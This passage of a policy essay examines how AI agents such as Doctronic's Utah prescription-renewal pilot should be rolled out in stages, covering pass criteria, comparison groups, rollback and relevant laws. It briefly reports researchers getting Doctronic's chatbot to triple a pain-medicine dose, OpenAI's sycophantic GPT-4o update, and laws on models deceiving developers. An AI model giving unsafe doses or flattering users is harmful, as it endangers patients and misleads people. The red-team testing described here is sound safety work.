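Utah later changed the rule for Doctronic so that each group of medicines must pass 250 prescriptions separately. This is a clear improvement because 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets provide little evidence about antidepressants. It also slows the pilot. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, so at most two groups can have reached 250 by then.

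The early results show why a provider has to define agreement in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those cases agreed with 91% of the recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, a measure that a second opinion could only raise. Doctronic's AI would meet the acne pilot's standard only if agreement were measured the second way, and it would miss Legion's 98% standard under both measures.

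The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and the AI has no access to the blood test, the AI and the physician may both approve an unsafe renewal and be counted as agreeing. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic criticize the AI's safeguards because rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that medical records would help, but recommends encouraging patients to share them rather than requiring them to. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and doctors and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions without full records. The memorandum relies more on limiting the harm a mistaken renewal could cause. It recommends removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list of drugs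 eligible for renewal, which the state has since done. For blood thinners, it proposes questions about bleeding before every renewal and a physician visit after about 90 days.

Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. That is about 0.6% of all requests, or more than 2% if the reviews covered only the renewals that the AI completed. Nobody has published how often physicians working without the AI make comparable mistakes.

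In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it can't justify later phases in which physicians no longer approve every renewal.

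Doctronic's AI has also been cautious. Physicians thought 31% of the cases it passed to them did not need their attention, and one of the company's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might be sensible, but the evidence so far comes from the more cautious version, so the company would need to test the new version on the cases that the old one passed to physicians.

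### The parts of a sound rule

**Pass criteria.** Before a stage begins, a provider should decide what figure is needed to pass, how to count it, and what happens if the stage falls short. In Utah, a company that misses a benchmark doesn't advance. Serious errors need their own limit, like the hard stops in the acne pilot, because a good average can still include one dangerous prescription in 100. The figure must also be based on enough cases. Legion can pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 cases (1.6%), which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

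The decision to widen a rollout should use a comparison group that works without the new system. The food-order company CloudKitchens used one in 2025 to catch faulty software releases that its engineers had overlooked. The published plans for Utah's pilots don't include one. The state could send a random half of eligible requests to physicians working without the AI, and have other physicians judge all the decisions without knowing which group they came from. It could then compare the number of disputed renewals in each group to tell whether 13 is high.

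If ordinary criminals ignore a small release, the provider can **pay people to attack it** from inside the early cohort, using normal accounts and test data. Some of this already happens in Utah. An outside team reported possible weaknesses in Doctronic, and the state says that independent firms test the safeguards of active pilots. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) describes researchers who got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a dose of pain medicine. Doctronic's renewal system has some separate safeguards, so an attack on the chatbot is weak evidence about the renewal system. About 300 attempts at a given kind of attack would have to fail in a row to show that fewer than 1% succeed.

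In a shadow run, the agent proposes actions but does not take them. The first stage of each Utah pilot comes close, since nothing reaches a pharmacy until a physician approves it. But a physician who sees the AI's answer first may be inclined to accept it, so a stricter version would have the physician decide before comparing answers. Shadow runs suit single decisions better than long tasks, in which later steps depend on what earlier ones changed.

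A provider can also replay recorded traffic through a new version, as OpenAI did in 2026 with old ChatGPT conversations and its staff's coding sessions. Replay offers far more cases than a small release. Nolla's 10,000 test cases, for example, are 20 times as many as its first 500 patients. If none had contained a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.03%. But Nolla's adviser gave no error count, and the test photographs may have been clearer than the ones patients take at home.

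Before a rollout widens, the provider should rehearse the rollback at the size of the next stage and check that it can undo what the agent has already done. In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the AI to full physician review. Full review is easy with ten patients a day, but with 2,000 a day, at three minutes each, it would take 100 hours of physicians' time every day.

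**The interval between stages** has to be longer than the time it takes for a failure to appear and for the provider to learn of it and roll back the update. OpenAI didn't leave enough time with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, which reached all users before the company recognised the problem. Stages defined only by a number of patients can also end too soon. If 400 people signed up for acne treatment in a week, the second stage could end before any of them knew whether the treatment worked. A rule should set a minimum time as well as a minimum number of users.

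### What should end an organisation's wait

An organisation that waits can likewise use the evidence below, rather than a fixed date, to decide when to start. A rule such as "We will start in June" is poor because nobody may have tested the agent on relevant work by then.

| Question | Evidence that would justify starting |
|---|---|
| How often does it fail? | Failures per task for the current version, over at least 3 ÷ the highest acceptable failure rate |
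| Do those tasks resemble ours? | Results from similar work, such as payroll, with similar permissions |
| Can outsiders attack it? | Recent tests by people who could adapt their attacks, with the success rate and the number of attempts |
| How does the provider handle failures? | A dated account of at least one incident, from the first report to the repair |
| Does it work here? | A shadow run on the organisation's own tasks, with a person checking the proposed actions |
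| What is the most it can damage? | Permission limits and a backup that the agent can't reach, both tested |
| Can we stop it? | A rehearsal in which staff switch it off and restore the data |
| Who pays? | Terms that leave the provider responsible for its mistakes |

A firm with 50 employees who each have 20 suitable tasks a week could shadow 3,000 tasks in three weeks. If the agent made no serious mistakes, the firm could put the upper bound on its rate of serious mistakes at 1 in 1,000. That might be low enough for drafting letters but not for paying suppliers, so the firm could start using the agent for letters while it continues to delay using it for payments.

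Assessing the last row of the table requires a careful reading of the contract. In May 2026, Doctronic's terms limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. That month, Utah's AI office proposed exempting renewals in the pilot from the limit, but a paper published at the end of August and cited by Nonalgorithmic still described a cap on damages. Nonalgorithmic advises patients to ask who reviews a request, what information the system can see, and what rights they give up.

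A new model or permission should reopen the questions it affects. The organisation also needs a date to review the evidence, though reaching that date shouldn't by itself end the wait. If the provider still hasn't published failure rates after six months, the organisation can choose another product or restrict the agent to reversible tasks.

### What the law requires

Few AI laws cover the everyday failures of an email or shopping agent. The main ones apply either to uses that legislators consider high-risk or to the most powerful models.

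| Rule | When it applies | Whom it covers | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally from 2 August 2026; Parliament and Council backed a delay to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Usually 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
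| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for the largest | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

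The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are the closest equivalent to post-marketing surveillance of medicines. They require a provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as people use it. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and suspend its use if they find a serious risk. These duties do not yet apply under the delayed timetable.

SB 53 concentrates on catastrophes. The incidents it covers include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that deletes a customer's database would not normally qualify. Older laws may cover a misdirected file. If the file contains personal data, for example, the EU's data protection rules generally give the responsible organisation 72 hours to tell the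 regulator.

None of these laws requires a staged rollout. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest, listing gradual expansion of access as one possible safety measure. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it, so a developer that promised staged releases in its framework would have to keep that promise. The risk of a fine also gives cautious developers a reason to leave the promise out.

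Utah imposes stages only through agreements with companies that need an exemption from its rules. A company whose agent breaks no existing rule does not need to apply.

### Competition

Suppose another month in limited release would prevent $8 million of expected harm but lose the provider $5 million in sales to a rival. The delay would benefit society, but if the provider had to pay for only $2 million of the harm, it would come out $3 million ahead by expanding now. Its rival makes the same calculation, and each can cite the other as its reason for hurrying.

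Liability could make the provider wait by making it pay for more of the harm. A rule that held its rivals back for the same month could also make it wait, because it would lose fewer sales by doing so. A voluntary promise neither increases what the provider pays for harm nor holds back its rivals. A reporter presented the expansion of OpenAI's Dots agents as a move against a competitor, which is consistent with this competitive pressure.

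In Utah, a public office that doesn't sell the product decides when a pilot advances, which removes much of this pressure. But states can compete for pilots. Doctronic chose Utah partly for its "most mature AI sandbox" and has also talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. If companies took their pilots to whichever state required the fewest reviewed cases, a state that required more evidence might have no pilots to supervise.
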